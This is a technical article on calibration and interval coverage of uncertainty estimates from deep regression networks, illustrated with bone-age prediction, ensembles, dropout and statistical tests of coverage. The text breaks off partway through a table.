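# Calibration and Interval Coverage in Deep Regression, and the Danger of Overconfident Predictions

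## What a network's stated uncertainty claims

Regression means predicting a number on a continuous scale rather than a category. In medical imaging, for example, researchers train neural networks to estimate the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound image or a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Such a network can also estimate how far off its number may be. Calibration is how well this stated uncertainty matches observed outcomes. A network is overconfident when it states less uncertainty than its errors warrant. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, warn that overconfident uncertainty estimates may give users "a false sense of security", which arguably makes a model less fit for safety-critical work than one that gives no estimate.

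Bone age expresses the maturity of a child's skeleton as an age. Doctors use it to diagnose and treat growth disorders, and normally find it by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with an atlas of X-rays typical of each age. Suppose a network estimates from one X-ray that a child's bone age is 120 months, with a 90% interval from 111 to 129 months. This example is invented, but errors of this size are realistic. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) tested BoneXpert, a program used in more than 200 hospitals, on 200 X-rays. BoneXpert's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.45 years, or 5.4 months. One of the researchers works for the program's maker.

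The 90% means that if the network produces such intervals for thousands of children, about nine in ten should contain the child's bone age. This is an average over all kinds of children, so coverage could be 95% for six-sevenths of them and 60% for the rest. It also does not measure whether an interval 18 months wide is useful to the doctor. The child's bone age needs a definition too, since nobody can look it up. Martin and colleagues define the true value as the average rating of very many experts. A test set usually holds one expert's rating, or the average of a few, and an interval of the right width for the average of very many experts may be too narrow for a single expert's rating.

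### From a distribution to an interval

A standard regression network outputs a single number for each input. *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors* (Keren, Cummins and Schuller, 2018) points out that there is no obvious way to get an interval from that number, so the network has to output more. The fullest option is a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible values of the outcome for that input.

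Suppose the predictive distribution in the example is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 120 months and a standard deviation of 5.5 months. About 68% of the distribution then lies within 5.5 months of the mean. The 5% quantile, the value with 5% of the distribution below it, is 120 − 1.645 × 5.5, or about 111 months, and the 95% quantile is about 129 months. The range between them is a 90% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome of a new case with 90% probability. That 90% is called the nominal level.

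Coverage is the observed fraction of outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals. Faghani, Horst and Erickson (2024), in *A Technical Exploration of Bone Age Prediction with Machine Learning Regression Algorithms*, built a network at the Mayo Clinic that outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles directly. They aimed for coverage of at least 90% and got 97%, so their intervals were conservative. If coverage had been 75%, the network would have been overconfident, because its intervals would have been too narrow for its errors.

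A prediction interval is easily confused with a confidence interval for a mean, but it can be far wider. In *Bone age assessment* (Tewattanarat, Chaisiwamongkol and colleagues, 2026), radiologists and endocrinologists read the same 1,724 hand X-rays. The readings of the two specialties differed by 0.17 months on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.57 months. For individual children, though, the range expected to hold 95% of the differences ran from about −16 to +17 months. More X-rays would narrow the confidence interval by estimating the average more precisely, but they would not make two doctors agree more closely on the next child. A patient needs the wider range, and a report that gives the confidence interval instead makes individual readings look much more precise than they are.

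Checking one nominal level is also a fairly weak test. Gustafsson and colleagues call intervals perfectly calibrated if their coverage equals the nominal level, which they usually set at 90%. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, ask for agreement at every level at once. If F⁻¹(p) is the quantile of the forecast at level p, and Y the outcome, then

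P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

An interval's coverage follows by subtraction from its two quantiles. If 95% of outcomes fall below their predicted 95% quantiles and 5% fall below their predicted 5% quantiles, then 90% fall in between. A network's 90% intervals may well have the right coverage even if its 50% intervals do not.

### Noise and ignorance

Researchers commonly divide predictive uncertainty into an aleatoric part, from noise in the outcome, and an epistemic part, from limited knowledge of the right model. In the study by Tewattanarat and colleagues, three experts used the same atlas to estimate a girl's bone age from one hand X-ray, and their readings were 8 years 10 months, 11 years 0 months and 10 years 0 months. If the outcome is one expert's reading, this variation is aleatoric, because no amount of training data would let a network predict which of the three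 it will be.

A child with a rare skeletal disorder gives an example of epistemic uncertainty. If the training data contain no such hands, many different networks would fit those data equally well and disagree about this child. BoneXpert deals with the problem by refusing. Among some 14,000 X-rays it rejected 59 because it could validate too few of the bones, and Martin and colleagues report that these images showed clearly abnormal bones, a wrong pose or poor quality. (Poor quality is arguably noise, so even this example is not pure.)

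*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that this division depends on the chosen class of models, because a richer model that tracks more variables may explain what another treats as noise. For example, Faghani and colleagues' network for estimating bone age takes the child's sex as an input along with the image, since boys and girls mature at different rates. Without that input, any part of the sex difference not visible in the image would look like random scatter.

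*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither noise nor removable by any amount of data from the distribution the model meets in use, yet a single observation obtained in another way would eliminate it. This is a problem for the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. The case of the child with the rare disorder is loosely similar, because training on another ten thousand ordinary hands would help very little.

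A popular formula separates the two parts using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It subtracts the average entropy of the predictions from the individual models that remain plausible from the entropy of the overall prediction. The difference is labelled "epistemic" and the subtracted average "aleatoric". Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the subtracted average is only an estimate, made from finite data, of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that it can be highly inaccurate. A network's "aleatoric" output is therefore not a measurement of the noise in the world. The labels do not matter for coverage, because an interval has to be wide enough for both sources together, and counting how often it contains the outcome tests only the total.

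### Three sets of data

A trustworthy coverage figure needs three separate sets of cases: training data to fit the network's weights, calibration data to adjust the interval widths after training, and test data used only to measure coverage. Faghani and colleagues used 12,611 images for training, 700 for calibration and 725 for the final check. They call the last group the validation set, but Keren and colleagues use that name for the data on which they tune their intervals, so it is safer to go by how a set was used than by its name.

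Interval widths are set on separate calibration cases because a network typically fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so widths based on training errors come out too narrow. Testing requires a third set of cases, because the widths were adjusted until about 90% of the calibration cases fell inside their intervals.

An experiment by Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, isolates the effect of the calibration data. They trained a network to predict bone age as a mean and a standard deviation, using 60% of the images for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing. On the calibration cases, the interval had to extend 2.40 stated standard deviations on each side of the mean to reach 90% coverage. A correct normal distribution would need only 1.645, so the network's standard deviations were too small.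 With the factor of 2.40, the intervals covered 90.1% of the test cases. The researchers then added random errors to the bone ages in the calibration set without changing the network. The factor rose to 3.31, which made every interval about 40% wider and raised coverage of the true test values to 94.1%, above the 90% target.

### Calibrated and useless

Coverage on its own is easy to achieve. In the collection of X-rays that Faghani and colleagues used, the mean bone age was 127.2 months and the standard deviation was 41.7 months. Someone who never looks at an X-ray could give every child the same 90% interval, from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the whole collection. If bone ages roughly follow a normal distribution, that interval is 59 to 196 months, or about 5 to 16 years. It has the right coverage, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about a particular child. Cohen and colleagues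 used the same public collection and got intervals with the same coverage and an average width of 0.66 population standard deviations, or about 27 months, which is a fifth of the width of the shared interval.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) used a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* to show that coverage alone can fail to distinguish a forecaster who uses relevant information from one who ignores it. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. A "climatological" forecaster, named after the practice of forecasting from historical weather records, ignores μ and always forecasts the overall distribution of outcomes, which has mean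 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were 3.29 wide and covered 90.0% of outcomes, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65 wide and covered 90.7%.

Calibrated forecasts can differ in sharpness, the narrowness of their intervals or predictive distributions. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Anyone can compute it before the outcomes are known, or increase it by halving every width, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. The group conjectured that this aim leads to ideal forecasts, but they acknowledged its limits. They constructed two forecasts that pass the pooled test of calibration because their errors cancel out, even though their variances are, on average, smaller than those of the true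 distributions. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on how strict a form of calibration it requires.

Sometimes wide intervals are the best a model can do. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction*, Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) computed 90% intervals for the ages of people between 6 and 22 from brain scans. Median coverage over 100 random splits of the data was 91%, but the intervals were 7.36 years wide, nearly half the age range. The model's root-mean-square error was 2.20 years, and if errors of that size were normally distributed, 90% intervals would need to be about 7.2 years wide. Narrowing every interval would therefore reduce coverage. The researchers would need a more accurate model to get narrower intervals without losing coverage, or one that can distinguish easy scans from hard ones.

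### Why one child proves nothing

Suppose the child with the interval from 111 to 129 months has a bone age of 133 months. The interval could still be right, because one in ten should miss. Nor would a bone age of 121 months confirm it, since the interval from 5 to 16 years also contains that value. The forecast is a distribution, but we observe only a single number. We would like to compare the forecast with the true distribution for this child, but that distribution is hypothetical. An outcome of 200 months would be strong evidence against the normal distribution underlying the interval, though the interval alone does not specify how far away the misses should fall.

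Ten children are not enough to check coverage either. Intervals with an actual coverage of 90% will contain the true value for at least nine out of ten children about 74% of the time. Intervals with an actual coverage of only 80% will do so about 38% of the time, so an overconfident network often passes such a small test.

Checking a classifier's probabilities also requires many cases, but the check is more direct. If a classifier gives a group of children a 0.8 probability of having a growth disorder, one can see whether about 80% of them have it. In regression, each forecast is a whole distribution, and two children hardly ever receive the same one, so the usual check pools children with different forecasts.

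Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, set out what gets lost in the pooling. The strongest kind of calibration they consider, auto-calibration, requires that among all cases with the same forecast the outcomes follow exactly that forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes this is the check just described. For real-valued outcomes they judge it "very difficult, if not impossible" to check. What people can check is probabilistic calibration, the condition that Kuleshov and colleagues use, which ensures that intervals between quantiles have their nominal coverage on average. (Even auto-calibration would not expose the forecaster who gives everyone the population's distribution. That forecast is exactly right for the group that receives it, namely everybody.)

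Another forecaster in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, this one devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, shows that prediction intervals can have nearly the right coverage overall even when every forecast is wrong. In each round, it picks at random one of three faulty forecasts: one with a mean half a unit too high, one with a mean half a unit too low, and one with the right mean but a standard deviation 30% too large. The 90% intervals with a shifted mean cover about 86% of outcomes, and the overly wide ones cover about 97%. Across all 10,000 forecasts, the intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes.

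## How regression networks produce uncertainty, and why it is often too small

Each training X-ray is labeled with a bone age, but not with the right amount of uncertainty. A network has to infer how wide its predictive distributions should be from one outcome per case, usually using the same cases from which it learns to predict. This is the main reason the distributions tend to be too narrow. How narrow they are depends on what each method computes.

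### A mean and a variance from one network

The most direct method gives the network two outputs for each input: the mean μ and the variance σ² of a normal distribution. Ordinary training minimizes the squared error (y − μ)², where y is the outcome. The variance does not appear in that formula, so the network cannot learn one from it. Researchers therefore replace the squared error with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

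L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant.

L is small when the predicted distribution has a high density at the outcome. If a prediction of bone age is off by 10 months, L without its constant is 3.6 for a predicted standard deviation of 5 months, 2.8 for 10 months and 3.1 for 20 months. Too small a standard deviation inflates the second term, while too large a one inflates the first. Over many cases, the network learns to predict larger variances for the kinds of input on which it makes larger errors. The 90% interval for each prediction is then μ ± 1.645σ.

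*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends this kind of loss because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. This guarantee holds for the average over all possible cases, but not for the average that training minimizes, which is over a finite set of cases that a large network can partly memorize.

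### Quantile regression

A network can also output the ends of an interval directly, without assuming a bell curve. To learn the quantile at level ν, it minimizes the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q and an outcome y, this is

max[ν(y − q), (ν − 1)(y − q)].

At the 95% level, each month by which the outcome exceeds q adds 0.95 to the loss, and each month by which it falls short of q adds only 0.05. Raising q slightly therefore lowers the loss for outcomes above it and raises the loss for outcomes below it. These changes balance when 95% of outcomes lie below q, so the loss is lowest when q is the 95% quantile. The bone-age network of Faghani and colleagues works this way, with one output for each end of its 90% interval. Such an interval can be lopsided, which is useful when large errors are more common in one direction.

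### Dropout and ensembles

The variance or quantiles from a single network do not directly account for epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are meant to capture it by comparing several predictions.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely on only a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The user passes the same X-ray through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units switched off each time, and gets 50 slightly different predictions. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who proposed the method, interpreted each pass as an approximate draw from a Bayesian posterior, here the distribution of plausible network weights given the training data. The method needs only one training run, but the passes hardly differ if the dropout rate is too low,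 and the predictions get worse if it is too high.

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, usually with the same architecture and training data. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest five networks. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, as is common in other kinds of ensemble, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and deep networks benefit from more data.

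If each of M networks (or each of M dropout passes) outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the combined prediction is the average mean μ̄, and the combined variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average predicted variance and the second is the disagreement between the members. Suppose five networks estimate a child's bone age as 116, 118, 120, 122 and 124 months, each with a standard deviation of 5 months. The average variance is 25 and the disagreement is 8, so the combined variance is 33, which gives a standard deviation of 5.7 months and a 90% interval of 120 ± 9.4 months. Papers usually label the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

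Evidential regression is meant to estimate both terms in a single pass through one network. Instead of one mean and one variance, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports the main criticism, that the training loss alone does not determine the epistemic part, so two networks with exactly the same loss can give different epistemic uncertainties. In the usual version, the network outputs four numbers, but the resulting predictive distribution has only three parameters (a centre, a width and the heaviness of its tails), and the likelihood of the training data depends only on those three. More recent versions add calibration objectives to training.

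### Why small training errors lead to small variances

For a single training case, the best variance follows from setting the derivative of L with respect to σ² to zero:

1/(2σ²) − (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) = 0, so σ² = (y − μ)².

The likelihood loss is therefore lowest when the stated variance equals the squared error. If the network has to give the same variance to a group of similar cases, the best value is their mean squared error. These errors are measured on the training cases, where a flexible network can bring μ close to y by fitting even the part of y that is pure noise, and the best σ² shrinks along with the error. A new child's bone age comes with different, unseen noise, so the error is larger than the variance indicates. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021) gives this derivation and concludes that the method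 systematically underestimates the variance.

Linear regression shows how large the effect can be. For a correct linear model with p coefficients, fitted to n cases whose noise has variance s², the expected squared error is s²(1 − p/n) on the training cases and s²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes for the same inputs. With 50 coefficients and 100 cases, the expected squared error on new outcomes is three times that on the training cases. A standard deviation based on the training errors is then too small by a factor of about 1.7, and nominal 90% intervals cover only about 66% of new outcomes. These formulas do not apply to deep networks, which often have more weights than training cases and still predict well, but the bias is in the same direction.

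Quantile regression has the same weakness. The pinball loss for a single case is zero when q equals y, whatever the quantile level, so a network that fits every training case exactly would predict the same value for its 5% and 95% quantiles, and its intervals would have zero width.

Adding the disagreement term does not necessarily make up for this. Laves and colleagues trained three image networks on each of four medical tasks, with variance outputs and Monte Carlo dropout, and found that the intervals were generally too narrow. For bone age, they used 6,811 training images from the same public collection that Faghani and colleagues used. The 90% intervals of one network, DenseNet-201, contained only about 50% of the test values. If the errors were normally distributed, their actual standard deviation was about 2.4 times the predicted one.

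If overfitting is the cause, a network with plenty of data for its size should be much better calibrated. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (Ethier, 2025) describes such a network, which predicts how much a radio signal weakens between transmitter and receiver. It had 4,546 weights and was trained on roughly 480,000 measurements from five British towns and cities, then tested on a sixth. Its 95% intervals covered 95.1% of the measurements, averaged over all six choices of test location. Networks with more than 10,000 weights did worse on validation data, which Ethier attributes to overfitting.

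Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained a network of nearly the same size, with about 4,900 weights, on only 30 to 500 cases. It also output a mean and a variance, but its predicted variance collapsed during training, and its nominal 90% intervals had coverage near zero on all the real datasets. The amount of data may not explain the whole contrast, because the two studies differ in other ways. For example, Ethier used dropout during training and stopped early.

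### What early stopping costs

Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted its training cases as closely as it can. Networks tend to learn broad patterns first and the noise of individual cases later. Early in training, errors on training cases and new cases are therefore still similar, so a variance that matches the training errors also roughly matches the errors on new cases.

Laves and colleagues show this in the training curves of one network. At around epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the predicted variance was about right for the test cases, but the squared error on those cases had not yet reached its lowest point. With further training, the predictions for new cases improved, but the errors on the training cases fell faster and pulled the predicted variance down with them. As a result, the network with the lowest validation error predicted a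 variance that was considerably too small. Stopping early would have given wider, better calibrated intervals around worse estimates. Laves and colleagues preferred to keep the more accurate network and multiply its standard deviations by a constant after training.

The measure used to decide when to stop training also matters. Squared error ignores the predicted variance, so a network can become badly overconfident without its squared error getting worse. The likelihood on validation cases falls when the intervals become too narrow, so stopping when it is highest gives some protection.

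### What disagreement leaves out

Some ensembles consist of point predictors, which minimize the squared error and output no variance. The formula then includes only the disagreement between the predictions, not the average predicted variance. In the example with five bone-age estimates, the interval would shrink from 120 ± 9.4 to 120 ± 4.7 months. If 5.7 months was the right standard deviation, such intervals would cover the true value about 58% of the time instead of 90%.

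More training data can make this worse. With enough data, all members may find the same correct curve, while the outcomes still scatter around it. The interval's width and coverage then both shrink towards zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on 20 points scattered around the curve y = x³, with a noise standard deviation of 3. They found that the spread of plain predictors was a worse measure of uncertainty than a variance learned through the likelihood. Even someone who knew the curve exactly would need a 90% interval of about ±4.9 to account for the noise. The spread of plain predictors omits this noise on any task, not just this toy problem. The intervals from one ensemble for dosing the blood thinner warfarin covered only 24.9% of doses.

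Disagreement between networks can be too small even when the outcome contains no noise. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten point predictors on 85 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a barrier to estimate how far one point on the beam would move over time. A band of two standard deviations on each side of their mean should cover about 95% of the values if the errors are normal, but it covered 42.2%. Noise cannot explain the shortfall, because the simulator always gives the same result for the same design. The ten networks shared an architecture and training data, so they presumably made similar errors, which comparing them cannot reveal.

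In the same study, Monte Carlo dropout had 100% coverage, which means its band was too wide for a nominal 95%. Chavare again computed the band from disagreement alone, and nothing in the training compared the spread of the passes with the size of the errors, so the good coverage may be partly luck. There were also only five test simulations, each with 101 time steps, and neighbouring steps are too similar to count as separate tests.

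An ensemble whose members do output variances can instead be underconfident. Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, predicted the aerodynamic forces on a missile with ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks. The larger the ensemble, the more underconfident it became. They explain this with a short proof. Let D be the disagreement term. The squared error of the averaged prediction is D lower than the members' average squared error, because some of their errors cancel. The formula for the combined variance adds D to the members' average variance. Squared error minus stated variance is therefore 2D lower for the ensemble than for its members on average.

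In the bone-age example, D is 8. If the five networks' average squared error really matches their predicted variance of 25, the squared error of their average prediction is 25 − 8 = 17, while the ensemble's predicted variance is 25 + 8 = 33. Its 90% intervals would then cover about 98% of normally distributed errors. If the individual networks are overconfident, the same shift helps, which may partly explain the good reputation of deep ensembles. But the size of the shift depends on how much the members' predictions disagree, and there is no reason for it to match the amount by which the members' variances are too small. It also depends on the number of members. On average, two networks have only half the disagreement of a very large ensemble, and sixteen have about 94% of it.

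### How the methods compare

*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, November 2025) compared these methods on photoplethysmography, the optical measurement of the pulse that smartwatches and finger clips use. One task was to estimate blood pressure from ten seconds of signal. The data came from surgery patients, and readings from inside an artery served as the true values. Each training set held more than 400,000 signals. In one version of the task, the training and test signals came from the same 1,293 patients. In the other, the 144 test patients did not appear in the training data. The study used two architectures, a smaller AlexNet and a larger ResNet, with five networks per ensemble.

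They report coverage as a fraction of the nominal level. The table converts this into ordinary coverage for intervals with a nominal level of 68.3%. The results are for systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure values), before any recalibration.

| Method | Same patients, AlexNet | Same patients, ResNet | New patients, AlexNet | New patients, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean and variance | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.1% | 64.9% |
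| Quantile regression | 65.1% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66.4% | 74.1% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 70.0% | 75.6% | 67.6% | 68.3% |

The single network and quantile regression were overconfident in all four settings, but by less than four percentage points. The ensemble's intervals were too wide for patients in its training data and about right for new patients. At a nominal level of 95.4%, coverage stayed between 92.8% and 96.9% for every method in every setting.

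These errors are small compared with the 50% coverage that Laves and colleagues found for nominal 90% intervals. Bench and colleagues had about 60 times as many training cases, although many came from the same patients. They also used the likelihood on validation data to decide when to stop training, whereas Laves and colleagues used the squared error. Both differences should reduce overconfidence, though neither study isolates their effects. The good coverage is also little evidence that the predictions are useful. On new patients, the estimates of systolic pressure were off by 12.3 to 12.9 mmHg on average, and always guessing the median of the training data would have been off by 14.9 mmHg.

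Whether the ensemble or dropout estimated uncertainty more accurately depended on the network architecture. For patients who also appeared in the training data, Bench and colleagues grouped predictions of systolic pressure by stated uncertainty and measured the average relative gap between stated and observed error. With AlexNet, the gap was 2.5% for the ensemble and 8.5% for dropout, but with ResNet it was 10.3% for the ensemble and 6.2% for dropout. They warn that other dropout rates or ensemble sizes might have changed the results, and draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

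The regression studies here do not support a general ranking of ensembles above Monte Carlo dropout in calibration, although *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* reports that researchers now generally hold this view. Laves and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble of five DenseNets on four tasks. Before any recalibration, the ensemble's stated variances matched the observed squared errors better for bone age, but dropout did better on the other three tasks: estimating the share of tumour cells in breast tissue, tracking surgical instruments and locating a needle. Dropout's coverage has been both too low (50% instead of 90% for bone age) and too high (74% instead of 68% for blood pressure). The clearest failures occurred in ensembles of plain point predictors and in single networks with little data for their size. All of these comparisons used test cases fairly similar to the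 training cases. When Gustafsson and colleagues used test data of a different kind from the training data, every method they tested became highly overconfident on many datasets.

Zhan and colleagues examined how methods rank by training six of them on 50 random subsets for each of several training sizes and scoring them with a measure that rewards both calibration and sharpness. They then estimated the probability that dropout is better on average than a deep ensemble. For predicting the energy efficiency of buildings, the probability was above 99% with 50 training cases and 2% with 200. It was 1% for the drag of yacht hulls with 50 cases, and 45% for the strength of concrete with 200. A ranking from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of the ranking on another, or even on the same dataset with more cases.

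Coverage also varied between random training sets. On the synthetic dataset with 50 training cases, its standard deviation was 4.7 percentage points for the dropout intervals and 16.9 points for a method that builds a distribution over network weights from snapshots taken late in training. With that much variation, a hospital that trained the same method twice on different patients could find good coverage once and clear overconfidence the next time.

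## Counting how often intervals contain the truth

Coverage is easy to compute. If 172 of 200 children have a bone age inside their 90% interval, the observed coverage is 86%. Deciding whether 86% is too low is harder, because intervals with a true coverage of 90% will occasionally cover only 172 of 200 children.

### The margin of error

If the cases are independent and each interval has probability p of containing its outcome, the observed coverage over n cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and 200 cases, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the observed coverage falls between 86% and 94% in about 95% of such tests. With 1,000 cases, the range is 88% to 92%.

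In practice the observed coverage p̂ is known and the actual coverage p is not. The Wilson interval is a confidence interval for p. It contains every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

meaning every actual coverage under which the observed one would be unremarkable. Solving for p gives the two ends, with z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

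For 172 hits out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 80.5% to 90.1%. The nominal 90% is just inside, so the network passes, but it would have failed with one fewer hit. Since 81% is also inside, passing is weak evidence that the coverage is right. A network with an actual coverage of 85% would pass this test almost four times in ten with 200 cases, but hardly ever with 1,000.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when every interval contains its outcome, because it gives a margin of error of zero. In *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration*, Kong (2026) forecast how much a lesion's size would change by the next CT scan. One model's 95% intervals contained the outcome for all 13 lesions in the abdomen and liver. The familiar formula would put the actual coverage at exactly 100%, while the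 Wilson interval runs from 77% to 100%. Kong used the more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval, which runs from 75% to 100%. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) compares these methods and recommends Clopper-Pearson only where it is essential to be conservative. The actual coverage of Wilson intervals is close to their nominal coverage.

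With a small test set, intervals that cover the truth too rarely can go undetected. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, rechecked a method that predicts the vibrational energy of molecules. Its 95% intervals covered 92% of 99 molecules, which is not significantly different from 95%. But the Wilson interval, in the slightly wider version that Pernot uses, runs from about 84% to 96%, so the result is also consistent with a method that misses three times as often as it should. Overly wide intervals are hard to detect as well. Pernot calculates that at least 150 cases are needed for an 80% chance of telling a coverage of 99% from a nominal 95%. By contrast, Faghani and colleagues found 97% coverage on 725 hand X-rays, which is clearly above their target of 90% because the Wilson interval runs from 95.5% to 98.0%.

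### Four scans of one patient are not four cases

All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose the 200 test scans come from 50 patients with four scans each. If something about a patient's anatomy makes the network's first estimate too high, the other three will probably be too high as well, so hits and misses come in blocks. The variance of the observed coverage is then larger by the factor

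1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of scans per patient and ρ is the correlation between hits on the same patient. Dividing the number of scans by this factor, known as the design effect, gives the effective sample size. If a patient's four intervals always hit or miss together, ρ is 1 and the 200 scans are worth only 50 independent cases. Intervals with an actual coverage of 90% would then show anything from about 82% to 98%.

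Real data usually fall somewhere in between. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) applies the same factor to the related problem of estimating a cutoff below which 90% of a population should fall. In one example, there are 50 groups of four measurements, with a correlation of 0.6 between measurements in the same group. The correlation between whether one measurement falls below the cutoff and whether another in its group does is only 0.32, so the 200 measurements are worth about 102 independent ones. A coverage test with that effective size would have a range of 84% to 96%.

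The correlation between a patient's errors is therefore the wrong number to put into the formula, and using it can overstate the effective sample size. Noonan constructs pairs of measurements that are equally likely to be identical or opposite in sign. Their correlation is zero, so they look independent. But if a patient's two errors always have the same size, whatever their signs, an interval that extends equally far above and below the prediction contains either both outcomes or neither, and the second scan adds nothing to the test. The effective sample size also depends on the level. Noonan examined a collection of documents in which about 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent observations at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile.

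Kong had 38 test lesions from 26 patients and handled the problem by resampling patients instead of lesions. Each of 5,000 rounds drew 26 patients at random, with repeats allowed, kept all of their lesions, and recomputed the coverage. The middle 95% of these coverage values is the confidence interval. This does not help if every prediction interval contained the truth, because every resample then has 100% coverage too. Kong also trained each neural network ten times from different random starting points, but did not count the results as 380 test cases, since retraining a network does not produce new patients. For the chest, 16 of 17 lesions had prediction intervals that contained the truth, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval for the coverage from 71% to 99.9%. Even that is too narrow if the prediction intervals for lesions in the same patient tend to miss together.

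### Checking every level

To check calibration at every level instead of only at 90%, Kuleshov and colleagues choose a series of levels, such as 10%, 20% and so on. For each level p they compute the share of test outcomes that fall at or below their predicted quantile, then plot that share against p. If the forecasts are calibrated, this calibration curve follows the diagonal, apart from sampling error. (The group also uses this curve to correct the quantiles.)

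Other papers plot the coverage of central intervals, which leave out equal probability at each end, against the nominal level. These curves are easy to confuse with quantile curves. An overconfident network's central-interval curve lies below the diagonal throughout, while its quantile curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, gives the same information without a choice of levels. For each case it records where the outcome fell in its predictive distribution:

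u = F(y),

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to y. In the example of the child with a predicted mean of 120 months and a standard deviation of 5.5 months, a bone age of 121 months gives u = 0.57 and one of 133 months gives u = 0.99. An outcome lies at or below the predicted quantile at level p exactly when u is at most p. The forecasts therefore meet Kuleshov and colleagues' definition if and only if the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, explain. The statistician A. P. Dawid proposed this check in 1984, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes a histogram of the values as the common way to assess this kind of calibration.

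The bars of such a histogram are never perfectly level. With 200 cases and ten bars, each bar should hold about 20 cases, and any count from 12 to 29 is unremarkable by the Poisson calculation that Pernot suggests. One of the ten bars may well fall outside that range by chance. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that formal tests of evenness are too strict in practice because they penalize even slight departures from calibration. These tests also assume independent errors, but forecasts made on the same date often go wrong together. Whole-number outcomes need a random adjustment because their PIT values are uneven even for ideal forecasts. This could matter for bone ages that a doctor reads off an atlas in coarse steps.

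### What each fault looks like

The table shows what four faulty networks would produce on a very large test set. The first three have normally distributed errors. The first network predicts half the correct standard deviation, and the second predicts double. The third predicts the correct standard deviation, but its predicted means are too low by one standard deviation on average. The fourth has no bias and predicts the correct standard deviation, but its errors follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution it predicts.

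| Fault | Outcomes below 5% quantile | Outcomes above 95% quantile | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Too narrow | 20.5% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 58.9% | 80.2% |
| Too wide | 0.05% | 0.05% | 82.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
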